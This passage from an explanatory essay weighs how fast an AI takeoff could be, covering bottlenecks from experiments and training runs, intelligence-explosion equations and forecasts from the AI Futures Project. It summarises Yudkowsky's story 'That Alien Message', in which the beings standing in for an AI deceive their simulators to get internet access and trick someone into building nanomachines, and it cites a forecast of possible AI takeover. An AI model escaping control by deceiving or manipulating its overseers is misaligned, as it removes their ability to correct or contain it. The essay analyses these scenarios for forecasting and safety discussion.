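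One commenter replied with an example from pure mathematics, which he assumed for simplicity needs no computing power. If there were a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times normal speed, he would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast, even though mathematical research also consists of many different activities. The copies could do everything the originals did, so every activity would speed up.

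This is a good reply to the argument about the ten activities. An AI that was only as good as a human at them, but 30 times as fast, would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. And the "superhuman AI researcher" in *AI 2027* is by definition at least as good as humans at everything the research requires. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the post's author accepted that he had misunderstood parts of the model, particularly this term, though he still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe.

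The reply is less convincing for time spent waiting. Mathematicians can check a proof by thinking about it, but AI researchers have to wait for models to train. The commenter agrees that limits on computing power could be very important. So once an AI can do all of a researcher's work, Amdahl's law supports the objection only to the extent that research requires waiting for machines or the physical world.

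### Changing how much waiting there is

The calculations above also assume that waiting takes up the same share of research time as it does when humans organise the work. Humans have had little reason to avoid a one-month test in a project that takes ten years anyway, but an AI for which that month felt like centuries would have a strong reason to look for an alternative.

Suppose the ten-year project includes twelve tests, each of which takes a month and depends on the one before. Waiting takes up a year, or 10% of the project, which limits the speed-up to a factor of ten. Now suppose a better researcher sees that only three of the tests are necessary. The waiting falls to three months and the limit rises to 40. If the researcher also finds a way to make the three tests independent and runs them at the same time, the waiting falls to one month and the limit rises to 120. Amdahl's law holds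 in each case, but applying it to the original plan would underestimate the limit by a factor of twelve.

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, makes this case at length. It grants that science needs experiments, but argues that a superintelligence could make them faster and smaller, run many more in parallel, and choose them better. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, it could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber, thousands of times in the time the original experiment would take. The reply also describes an existing laboratory robot that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. A more intelligent researcher might also learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one learns from a thousand.

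All of this is reasonable, but *Think Twice* also suggests that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds, which doesn't follow. A robot that runs 1,536 tests at once gets its results no sooner than if it had run one. The diamond grain lands sooner because it has a shorter distance to fall, but using fewer cells doesn't make each cell divide faster. Choosing tests better reduces the number needed, but the remaining tests still take time. The reply's historical example also shows only a modest speedup. In six years, the Second World War produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. *Think Twice* puts the rate of innovation at three to four times that of a similar period before the war, a figure it calls subjective.

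A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes a more ambitious comparison, between human research and evolution. Evolution takes millions of years to produce a new kind of flying animal. Humans built an aircraft 50,000 times heavier than the biggest bird within a thousand years, which would seem impossible to anyone who assumed that some steps must take as long as they do in evolution. People never considered using a method that takes a million years. An AI might likewise never consider a method that requires months of experiments, and find another route.

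The comparison is a good warning against assuming that today's methods are the only ones. But aircraft builders still tested their designs, and the methods they used instead of evolution took years. The post's author also answered that the AI in question is not yet a superintelligence. Its abilities would be uneven, and it might not plan well enough to get around its own weaknesses.

The commenter suggests that an AI could make its discoveries on very small models, which train quickly, but might then need one or two large training runs to combine them. If a large run takes weeks, even this optimistic route would take too long for a one-day takeoff, though it could easily fit into a few months.

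### Amodei's limits on a fast transition

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the objection to estimate how fast AI could transform the world. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would do so within seconds or days, because building hardware and doing biological experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that such intelligence would add very little. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

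To judge what this country could achieve, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when everything else stays the same. He expects five things to limit those returns. Processes in the outside world can only go so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow things down, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. Most of these limits can loosen over time, for instance if an AI invents a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

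Amodei's most detailed estimate is for biology, where he has worked as a researcher. He thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that a lack of insight held the field back more than a lack of experiments did, so he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

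He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Since both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration, he can't be thinking of a single maximum speed. He argues that experiments take a certain time and that researchers have to do a certain number of them in sequence, while many lines of research can proceed in parallel. More AIs can pursue more lines at once, but they don't shorten the longest one. A very large population of AGIs might therefore achieve an enormous amount in a year, but still be unable to finish anything on its first day that requires a week of successive tests.

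These figures are guesses, as Amodei stresses, and they don't measure takeoff. They start from an AI that is already smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which is at or near superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. He discusses AI that builds better AI only in a footnote, and gives no timescale for it. He says it will probably happen but will matter less than one might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect.

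A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, disagreed and asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. Nobody can be, and a superintelligence might well get around many of them. But a one-day takeoff requires an AI that is not yet superintelligent to get around every long delay on its path within that day.

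## The case for a transition over months or a few years

The feedback loop that Yudkowsky describes and the wait for experiments that Kelly describes could both be real. AI research would then keep speeding up, but each round of improvement would still take days or months. Several researchers have tried to estimate how long the transition would take under these conditions, and most of their estimates fall between a few months and a few years.

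### More researchers on the same chips

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all of AI research and development while the stock of chips stayed the same. The paper calls such AI ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". ASARA would choose research questions, design and run experiments, and train and test new models. It might still be poor at law or medicine, so it need not be an AGI.

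Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up in two stages. Soon after ASARA exists, its developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make research much faster than it is today. The automated researchers would then improve the software they run on, so the same chips would support a larger or more capable workforce. If that effect is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating in a software intelligence explosion, which Eth and Davidson think could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

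Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large the first workforce of AI researchers could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also leaves out the chips that the researchers' experiments would need.

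### The law of motion

To find out whether progress would keep accelerating, these researchers use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, which can be thought of as the amount of useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but λ is lower if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, each percentage gain takes more effort than the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

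This is close to Bostrom's equation, with E^λ in place of optimization power and a recalcitrance that depends on A. Its advantage is that researchers can estimate the exponents from data.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Suppose that A doubles. The larger workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but the greater difficulty of further progress divides it by 2^(1 − φ). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than 1 − φ. Researchers express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

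r = λ / (1 − φ)

The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last. Research might still be very fast at first, because the workforce suddenly grew, but it would then slow down. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until r falls to 1 or something else limits it. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits.

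### How well anyone knows r

A simple way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If algorithms become twice as efficient in the time it takes the number of researchers to double, r is about 1. Eth and Davidson made this comparison in several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that software efficiency probably grows faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

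Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, with large uncertainty. Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. Only the language model interval lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess from other researchers.

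These figures may be too high. Training runs grew enormously over the same years, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, help mainly at large scale. The estimates may therefore attribute to software some gains that depended on more chips, and if so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But the figures may be too low, because most of the estimates leave out improvements made to models after their main training. They also treat one brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones, which probably understates the value of more capable AI.

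The data also mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which is a crude proxy. On this evidence, r is somewhat more likely to be above 1 than below it for language models, but a value of 0.8 would not be very surprising.

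### From a year in five weeks to a year in a day

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three subfields, getting λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

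This result holds only if r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. It is also sensitive to r. With λ still at 1.40, the same calculation gives a tenfold pace after about 11 months if r is 1.9 and about 27 months if r is 1.2.

Chan and colleagues' curve ends at the tenfold pace. The table extends it, so only the tenfold pace and its timing come from their paper.

| Pace compared with today | Time since full automation | A year's progress takes | Software efficiency compared with the start |
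|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 months | 6 months | 6 times |
| 10 times | 17 months | 5 weeks | 370 times |
| 100 times | 18.8 months | 3.7 days | 130,000 times |
| 365 times | 18.9 months | 1 day | 3.7 million times |

On this curve, the pace rises from a year of progress in five weeks to a year of progress in a day after only about two months. By then, software efficiency would be doubling every nine hours, and the equation would reach infinity within another two days. Someone who accepts the tenfold result but finds the one-day pace absurd needs a reason to think that progress would fall below the curve during those two months.

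The last two months require software to become another 10,000 times as efficient, and that much improvement may not be possible. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have checked such models mainly against growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations break down at the extreme, where infinite labour would give infinite progress in a finite time.

Even if the curve were accurate to the end, the whole transition would take much longer than a day. The first year's worth of progress would take almost ten months, and the takeoff could last up to 19 months, measured from full automation.

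A defender of the one-day position could object that the calculation starts too slowly, because it begins at today's pace and leaves out the first of Eth and Davidson's two stages, the sudden arrival of millions of automated researchers. If research were already ten times as fast on the first day, every time in the second column would shrink by a factor of ten, and the curve would reach the one-day pace in less than two months. Taken literally, the equation implies that a thousandfold increase in the workforce would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast with λ at 1.40, and 1,000 times as fast with λ at 1, which economists usually treat as its upper limit.

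Those figures are hard to believe, because a thousand times as many researchers could not make a training run finish a thousand times sooner. Like Bostrom's equation, this one has no term for time spent waiting. The time each round of improvement takes limits how fast progress can accelerate.

### One round of improvement

In the equation, an improvement joins the workforce the moment someone finds it. In practice, AI developers improve their systems in rounds:

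1. Researchers *propose* a change, such as a new training method.
2. They *experiment* with it, usually on small models.
3. They *train* a new model that includes the changes that worked.
4. They *evaluate* the new model to find out whether it is better and whether it is safe to use.
5. They *replace* the old model with the new one, which then works on the next round.

Fast thinking shortens the first step almost in proportion. It also helps with writing the code for an experiment and interpreting the results, but it does not speed up the computation itself. Evaluation includes running the new model on many tasks, some of them long. A company can then replace the old model with the new one almost at once.

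Suppose a round still takes at least a week after every available shortcut. Ten generations then take at least ten weeks, even if the AI thinks instantly. A smarter AI might need fewer generations because it gets more out of each one, but it would still have to wait at least a week for each.

Ord (2026) analyses this constraint mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the length of a round the "generation time" and shows that an explosion can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit. If generation times have any fixed minimum, the explosion cannot reach infinity in a finite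 time, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

Ord's theorem alone doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff, because a takeoff can be very fast without reaching infinity. The theorem matters in practice because a minimum generation time makes extreme speeds depend on implausibly large improvements between generations. At today's rate, software efficiency doubles about 2.7 times a year. If each generation took a week, making a year's progress every day would require each one to be about 400,000 times as efficient as the last. If each were only twice as efficient, a year's progress would take a little under three weeks, which is about 20 times today's pace.

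Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Improving pretraining, the first and longest phase of training a language model, takes months. An AI can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the code that connects it to tools and manages its work. But Ord thinks the quick loops would soon run out of improvements if the slower parts stayed the same, because an AI that keeps rewriting its scaffold still runs on the same model.

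He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would first speed up as AI took over from humans and the rounds got shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would become a steady exponential, much faster than today's, and eventually level off. If so, the accelerating curve of Chan and colleagues could describe the early part well but not the last two months.

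Ord also points out that these models describe greater *efficiency*, which is not the same as greater intelligence. Software that is 370 times as efficient could run 370 times as many copies of an AI, but more copies might not be able to do what a more intelligent AI could. He thinks the models give something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But he warns that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers.

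### Getting round long training runs

Training is the longest fixed step at present. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. On their curve, the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months, so about eight months after full automation, software would have to double in less time than such a run takes. Larger gains from each generation could make up for this for a while, but if runs stayed at three months, they would slow the acceleration long before it reached the one-day pace.

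Developers might avoid many of these runs by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, the further training a model receives after pretraining. For instance, the model might practise problems whose answers a computer can check. Post-training takes less time than pretraining a new model, but how much it could achieve without a new pretrained model is uncertain. Ord's worry about quick loops also applies to post-training.

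A more efficient training method would also shorten training runs. If a method needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same ability, a three-month run takes about nine days. Eth and Davidson think such gains might continually shorten both training runs and experiments, which would let progress accelerate even though researchers still have to wait for each run to finish.

But developers can't use all of an efficiency gain both to train faster and to train a better model. Suppose that training becomes 1,000 times as efficient. They could shorten a three-month run to about two hours, but the model would be no more capable than before. They could keep the run at three months and train a much more capable model. Or they could divide the gain equally, which would give a run of about three days and the equivalent of 32 times as much training.

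Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay automated research, and that nobody knows how much workarounds could reduce those delays. If the workarounds succeed reasonably well, a takeoff of several months looks quite possible. A one-day takeoff would require them to reduce the delays much more, and most of that reduction would have to happen before the day began.

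### Acceleration before full automation

Eth and Davidson start from AI that can already do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration can begin before that point. He separates two kinds of progress that the basic equation combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do.

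Progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both improve fast enough, so the slower of the two sets the limit. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need humans increasingly limit progress. If it only becomes capable of more tasks, the same chips have to spread the same amount of labour over more work.

In this model, the share of work left to humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Tadepalli estimates how quickly it shrinks using time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By his estimate, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles, so five doublings would leave humans about 1% of the work they do now. Progress can keep accelerating throughout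 this period if the rest of the loop is strong enough.

His central estimate of the returns on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the returns on efficiency are only 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. In his simulation, which drew each input at random from the range of published evidence, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws, though he cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker factor in 80% of the draws. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so limits on training and experiments could still prevent an explosion when both conditions hold.

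This affects the expected length of a takeoff in two opposite ways. If acceleration starts while humans still do part of the research, an AGI would arrive in a field already moving much faster than today's, and the time from AGI to superintelligence would be shorter than a calculation from today's pace suggests. But returns of 1.07 would make the acceleration very gradual. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, lowering r from 1.39 to 1.07 and leaving everything else unchanged delays the tenfold pace from a year and a half to about five and a half years. The two values of r are well within each other's margins of error, so the models are not yet precise enough to show whether a takeoff would last months or several years.

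### Forecasts from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts of takeoff. It combines models of this kind with its members' judgment, because, as AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* admits, there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation alone. Its forecasts refer to several milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* does so much of the programming that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
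- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* does AI research so well that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the project expects the passage from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to take a year and a half if there is no regulation or deliberate slowdown. This period only roughly matches takeoff as defined here. It starts early, because the Automated Coder can fall well short of AGI, and it ends before AI meets the DeepMind group's stricter standard for superintelligence.

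The project's latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If both milestones arrived in 2027, less than a year would separate them. The update also includes a simple model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

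This was a large change from less than three months earlier, when Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and accept that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

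Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update goes somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and worries that people will start to expect superintelligence in 2027. He also reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. This is consistent with Christiano's earlier argument that progress would be continuous.

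The project's dates have moved back and forth by years, but its estimates of how long the transition takes have changed less. *AI 2027* described a one-year takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) reports that the central dates in the project's December 2025 model were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about three years apart. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or longer if the growth of computing power and staff slowed down.

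## How far better reasoning can replace experiments

The length of a takeoff depends partly on how many experiments a better reasoner could skip, because researchers wait only for the experiments they have to run. Yudkowsky thinks it could skip most of them. In his view, scientists need so many experiments largely because they learn so little from each one, and a superintelligence would often find the answer in existing data.

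### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of this is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit (the answer to a yes/no question) per second. The signal lasts a month and a half and carries about four million bits. People work out that the bits form a picture, and after years of study two theories about it remain. One is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second picture arrives and supports the first theory.

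Over the following ages, the humans infer the physics of the senders' universe and conclude that they themselves live in a simulation. They persuade the senders to give them internet access, then read the senders' scientific papers and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. From the senders' first conversation with the humans to the end of the story, three days pass for the senders and half a billion years pass on Earth.

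The humans represent an AI, and the senders represent us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rate Newton's theory as more likely.

The events of the story support pure thought less than its moral does. Brilliant people work for years without being able to decide between the two theories, until the first 128 bits of the second picture settle the question. After the third picture, they have to make major revisions to the physics they worked out from the first two. Later, they depend on experiments that the senders have already done and on someone in the senders' world to mix the chemicals.

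Yudkowsky could answer that his humans are still far from ideal reasoners. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones and updates all of them with each new bit. It would need infinite computing power, so no real AI could carry it out. Yudkowsky accepts that, even with this procedure, one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. We can use this limit to calculate the smallest number of tests any reasoner would need.

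### Counting the tests

Suppose that an AI is considering a million equally likely hypotheses, of which exactly one is true. Each test gives a yes or a no and is never wrong. The best possible test splits the remaining hypotheses in half, so 500,000 are left after one test and 250,000 after two. For N hypotheses, the number of tests needed to be sure of finding the true one is at least:

log₂ N

For a million hypotheses this is 19.9, so the AI needs at least 20 tests, however intelligent it is.

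Real tests are sometimes wrong. If each one gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, it conveys less than one bit. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the average number of tests that are then necessary and sufficient to make the chance of a mistaken conclusion vanishingly small:

log₂ N / (1 − H(*p*)), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

H(*p*) is the share of a bit that is lost to error. If tests are wrong 10% of the time, H is 0.47, each test conveys 0.53 bits, and the AI needs about 38 tests. If they are wrong half the time, the results carry no information, and no number of tests is enough. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) compares such a search to sending a message through an unreliable channel, which can carry only a limited amount of information per use. The formula is exact only for very large N, so an AI that needed high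 confidence would need somewhat more than 38 tests.

More informative measurements can reduce the number of tests needed. A measurement with a thousand distinguishable results can convey almost ten bits, so two or three might replace twenty yes/no tests. Existing data may also have ruled out most of the million hypotheses. If a thousand are left, ten yes/no tests are enough. Scientists already do some of this narrowing, since, as Yudkowsky points out in *Einstein’s Speed*, they have to judge which ideas are worth testing before they test any.

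The core of his argument is sound. A better reasoner can get more out of old data and design more informative tests, but it cannot create information. If the existing data contain only ten bits about a question that takes twenty to settle, the other ten have to come from new observations.

### In sequence or all at once

If each of the twenty tests takes a day, running them one after another takes twenty days. An AI that designed all of them in advance could run them in parallel and finish in one day. For example, it could give each hypothesis a twenty-digit binary number and have each test determine one digit of the true hypothesis's number. No test would then depend on the result of another.

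This only works if the AI can test any set of hypotheses against the rest, and often it can't. Suppose the hypotheses are a million possible values for the temperature at which a new material melts, and each test heats one sample to a chosen temperature. The result only shows whether the melting point is above or below that temperature. Twenty tests in sequence are still enough, because each can halve the range. But to finish in one day, the AI would need a test between every two neighbouring values.

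| Days available | Tests per day | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

In the two-day plan, the first 999 tests divide the range into a thousand parts, and the next 999 search the part that contains the answer. With *r* days, the total number of tests is roughly *r* × N^(1/*r*). *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in a more realistic problem, where researchers intervene on some variables in a system to learn which cause which. Choosing each intervention based on earlier results can take exponentially fewer interventions than choosing them all in advance.

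An AI with plenty of equipment can make the search much shorter. Cutting it from twenty days to three takes about 15 times as many tests, which may be feasible, but cutting it to one day takes 50,000 times as many.

Some tests have to wait for others no matter how much equipment there is. An experiment may need a substance that an earlier experiment produces, or a result may show that none of the million hypotheses is true, in which case the AI has to draw up a new list. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, suggests that a superintelligence could survey all possible routes to a technology and take the one that needs the fewest experiments. That would help, but in an unexplored field it may be hard to tell in advance which route needs the fewest.

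### Yudkowsky and Soares's list

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discuss the experimental-loop objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, and they list ways to reduce the waiting.

An AI could *reinterpret old data* and find the answer there, if the data happen to bear on the question and people have missed what they imply.

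It could *find a faster test* that is about as reliable. An engineer doesn't need to wait for a metal part to break if a microscope shows the first cracks within an hour. But the engineer has to know that early cracks predict later failure, and usually someone learned that by waiting for parts to break.

It could *run many quick, unreliable tests at once*. By the formula above, about 168 tests that are wrong 30% of the time can replace 38 that are wrong 10% of the time, but only if their errors are independent. If a drug harms the liver in a way that never shows up in cultured cells, a thousand cell cultures will all give the same wrong answer.

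An AI could *combine tests* and work out the individual results afterwards. To find one contaminated sample among a thousand, a laboratory can mix the samples into ten overlapping pools and test those. Each sample goes into a different combination of pools, so the pattern of positive results identifies the contaminated one. If several samples are contaminated, the laboratory needs more pools because the pattern becomes ambiguous. An AI that is very good at analysis could interpret more complicated combinations than people can, as long as the results contain enough information to separate the causes.

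It could also *build for every likely outcome* instead of testing. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could take its ten best guesses and design a device that works whichever of them is true. By their account, GPS satellites carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This works well for a few uncertainties, but ten independent yes/no questions give 1,024 combinations, which may be too many for one device to handle. If the truth is not among the guesses, the device fails, and the AI has in effect run a slow and expensive test.

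Finally, they suggest that an AI could build faster laboratory equipment, such as bacteria that respond to radio signals, though it would first need the biology to make them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people already replace tests with thought when tests are expensive. Their example is space probes, whose designers spend years getting everything right before launch, whereas programmers run unfinished software all the time. The example does show that people test less when testing costs more. But probe designers also test their hardware extensively on the ground, and they use well-established physics and experience from earlier missions. The example is therefore better evidence that thought can reduce the number of full-scale tests than that it can replace testing.

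### What Einstein already knew

General relativity is the most famous case of a theory that was right before anyone tested it on new data. When Einstein completed it in 1915, he already knew that light always travels at the same speed, that all bodies fall at the same rate, and that Newton's theory predicts the motions of the planets almost perfectly. The main exception was Mercury. Its orbit slowly rotates, and 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century, about a hundredth of a degree, had no accepted explanation. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that Einstein's theory gave the right number without being adjusted to fit. The theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate, and British astronomers confirmed this during the eclipse of May 1919.

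When a journalist asked Einstein what he would have done if the eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, he replied that he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this answer in *Einstein's Arrogance*, on the site Read the Sequences. It takes about 27 bits of evidence to pick one hypothesis out of 100 million. Since Einstein picked the right equations, he must have had enough evidence to single them out. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to think of the theory but not enough to be confident in it, so he probably had much more.

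The weakness of this argument is that we are discussing Einstein because he turned out to be right. Many theorists have been just as confident and wrong, and if enough people guess, one of them can find the truth without enough evidence to justify confidence in it. Einstein himself published a figure for the bending of light in 1911, when his theory was still incomplete, that was about half the correct value. But he corrected it by further reasoning before any eclipse had given a usable measurement, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour.

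Yudkowsky and Soares say that general relativity went eight years without a test on new data and that the delay held up no real progress. Their eight years start from Einstein's mistaken prediction of 1911, and the completed theory went only three and a half years without such a test. They are still probably right that the delay did little harm. They regard the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and self-deception. A theory that gives the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession without any adjustment has passed a severe test, even though astronomers made the measurements decades earlier.

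But those measurements took generations of careful observation through telescopes. Einstein could do without a new experiment because earlier ones had already produced the data he needed.

Astronomers had blamed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet called Vulcan. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks an AI that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have done the same, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. The idea was reasonable, because in 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He later applied the same reasoning to Mercury, but nobody ever found Vulcan. Astronomers needed telescope observations to learn that the reasoning was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury.

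Zahavy concludes that language models cannot make the leap that Einstein made. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by giving an AI everything people knew before a historic breakthrough, but nothing learned later, and seeing whether it makes the breakthrough itself. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that in a similar test by a project called Machina Mirabilis, an AI limited to the knowledge of the early twentieth century failed to discover relativity or quantum physics. That result is weak evidence about what a far more capable AI could do with the same material.

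### AlphaFold and AlphaZero

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so AlphaFold is a good example of computation that replaces experiments. But it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured and collected in a public archive since 1971. It also compares each protein with related ones from other organisms, so it may be less reliable for artificial proteins that have no relatives. Researchers who design a new protein generally still make it and test it.

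An AGI would start with all existing archives of experimental data like the one used to train AlphaFold, and it might be able to build the equivalent of AlphaFold for many other fields without new measurements. In a field with no such archive, someone would have to do the experiments first.

AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, but it played tens of millions of them, so it doesn't show that reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed. Each game was a test that used almost no resources, and the results were perfectly accurate because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess.

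Scientists rarely have a simulation like that. Mathematics and some kinds of programming come close, since a computer can check a proof or run a program. In chemistry or medicine, the simulation is only an approximation, and an AI that practised in it for a million years might learn things that are true only in the simulation.

### When the data fit several theories

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal has examined Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple. He grants that three frames contain a lot of information. An AI might well infer from them that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object that is accelerating. But gravity is only one explanation for the acceleration. The camera could be in a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground could attract objects by some force unrelated to their mass. An AI that preferred simple theories might even favour such explanations,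 because Newton's theory requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture.

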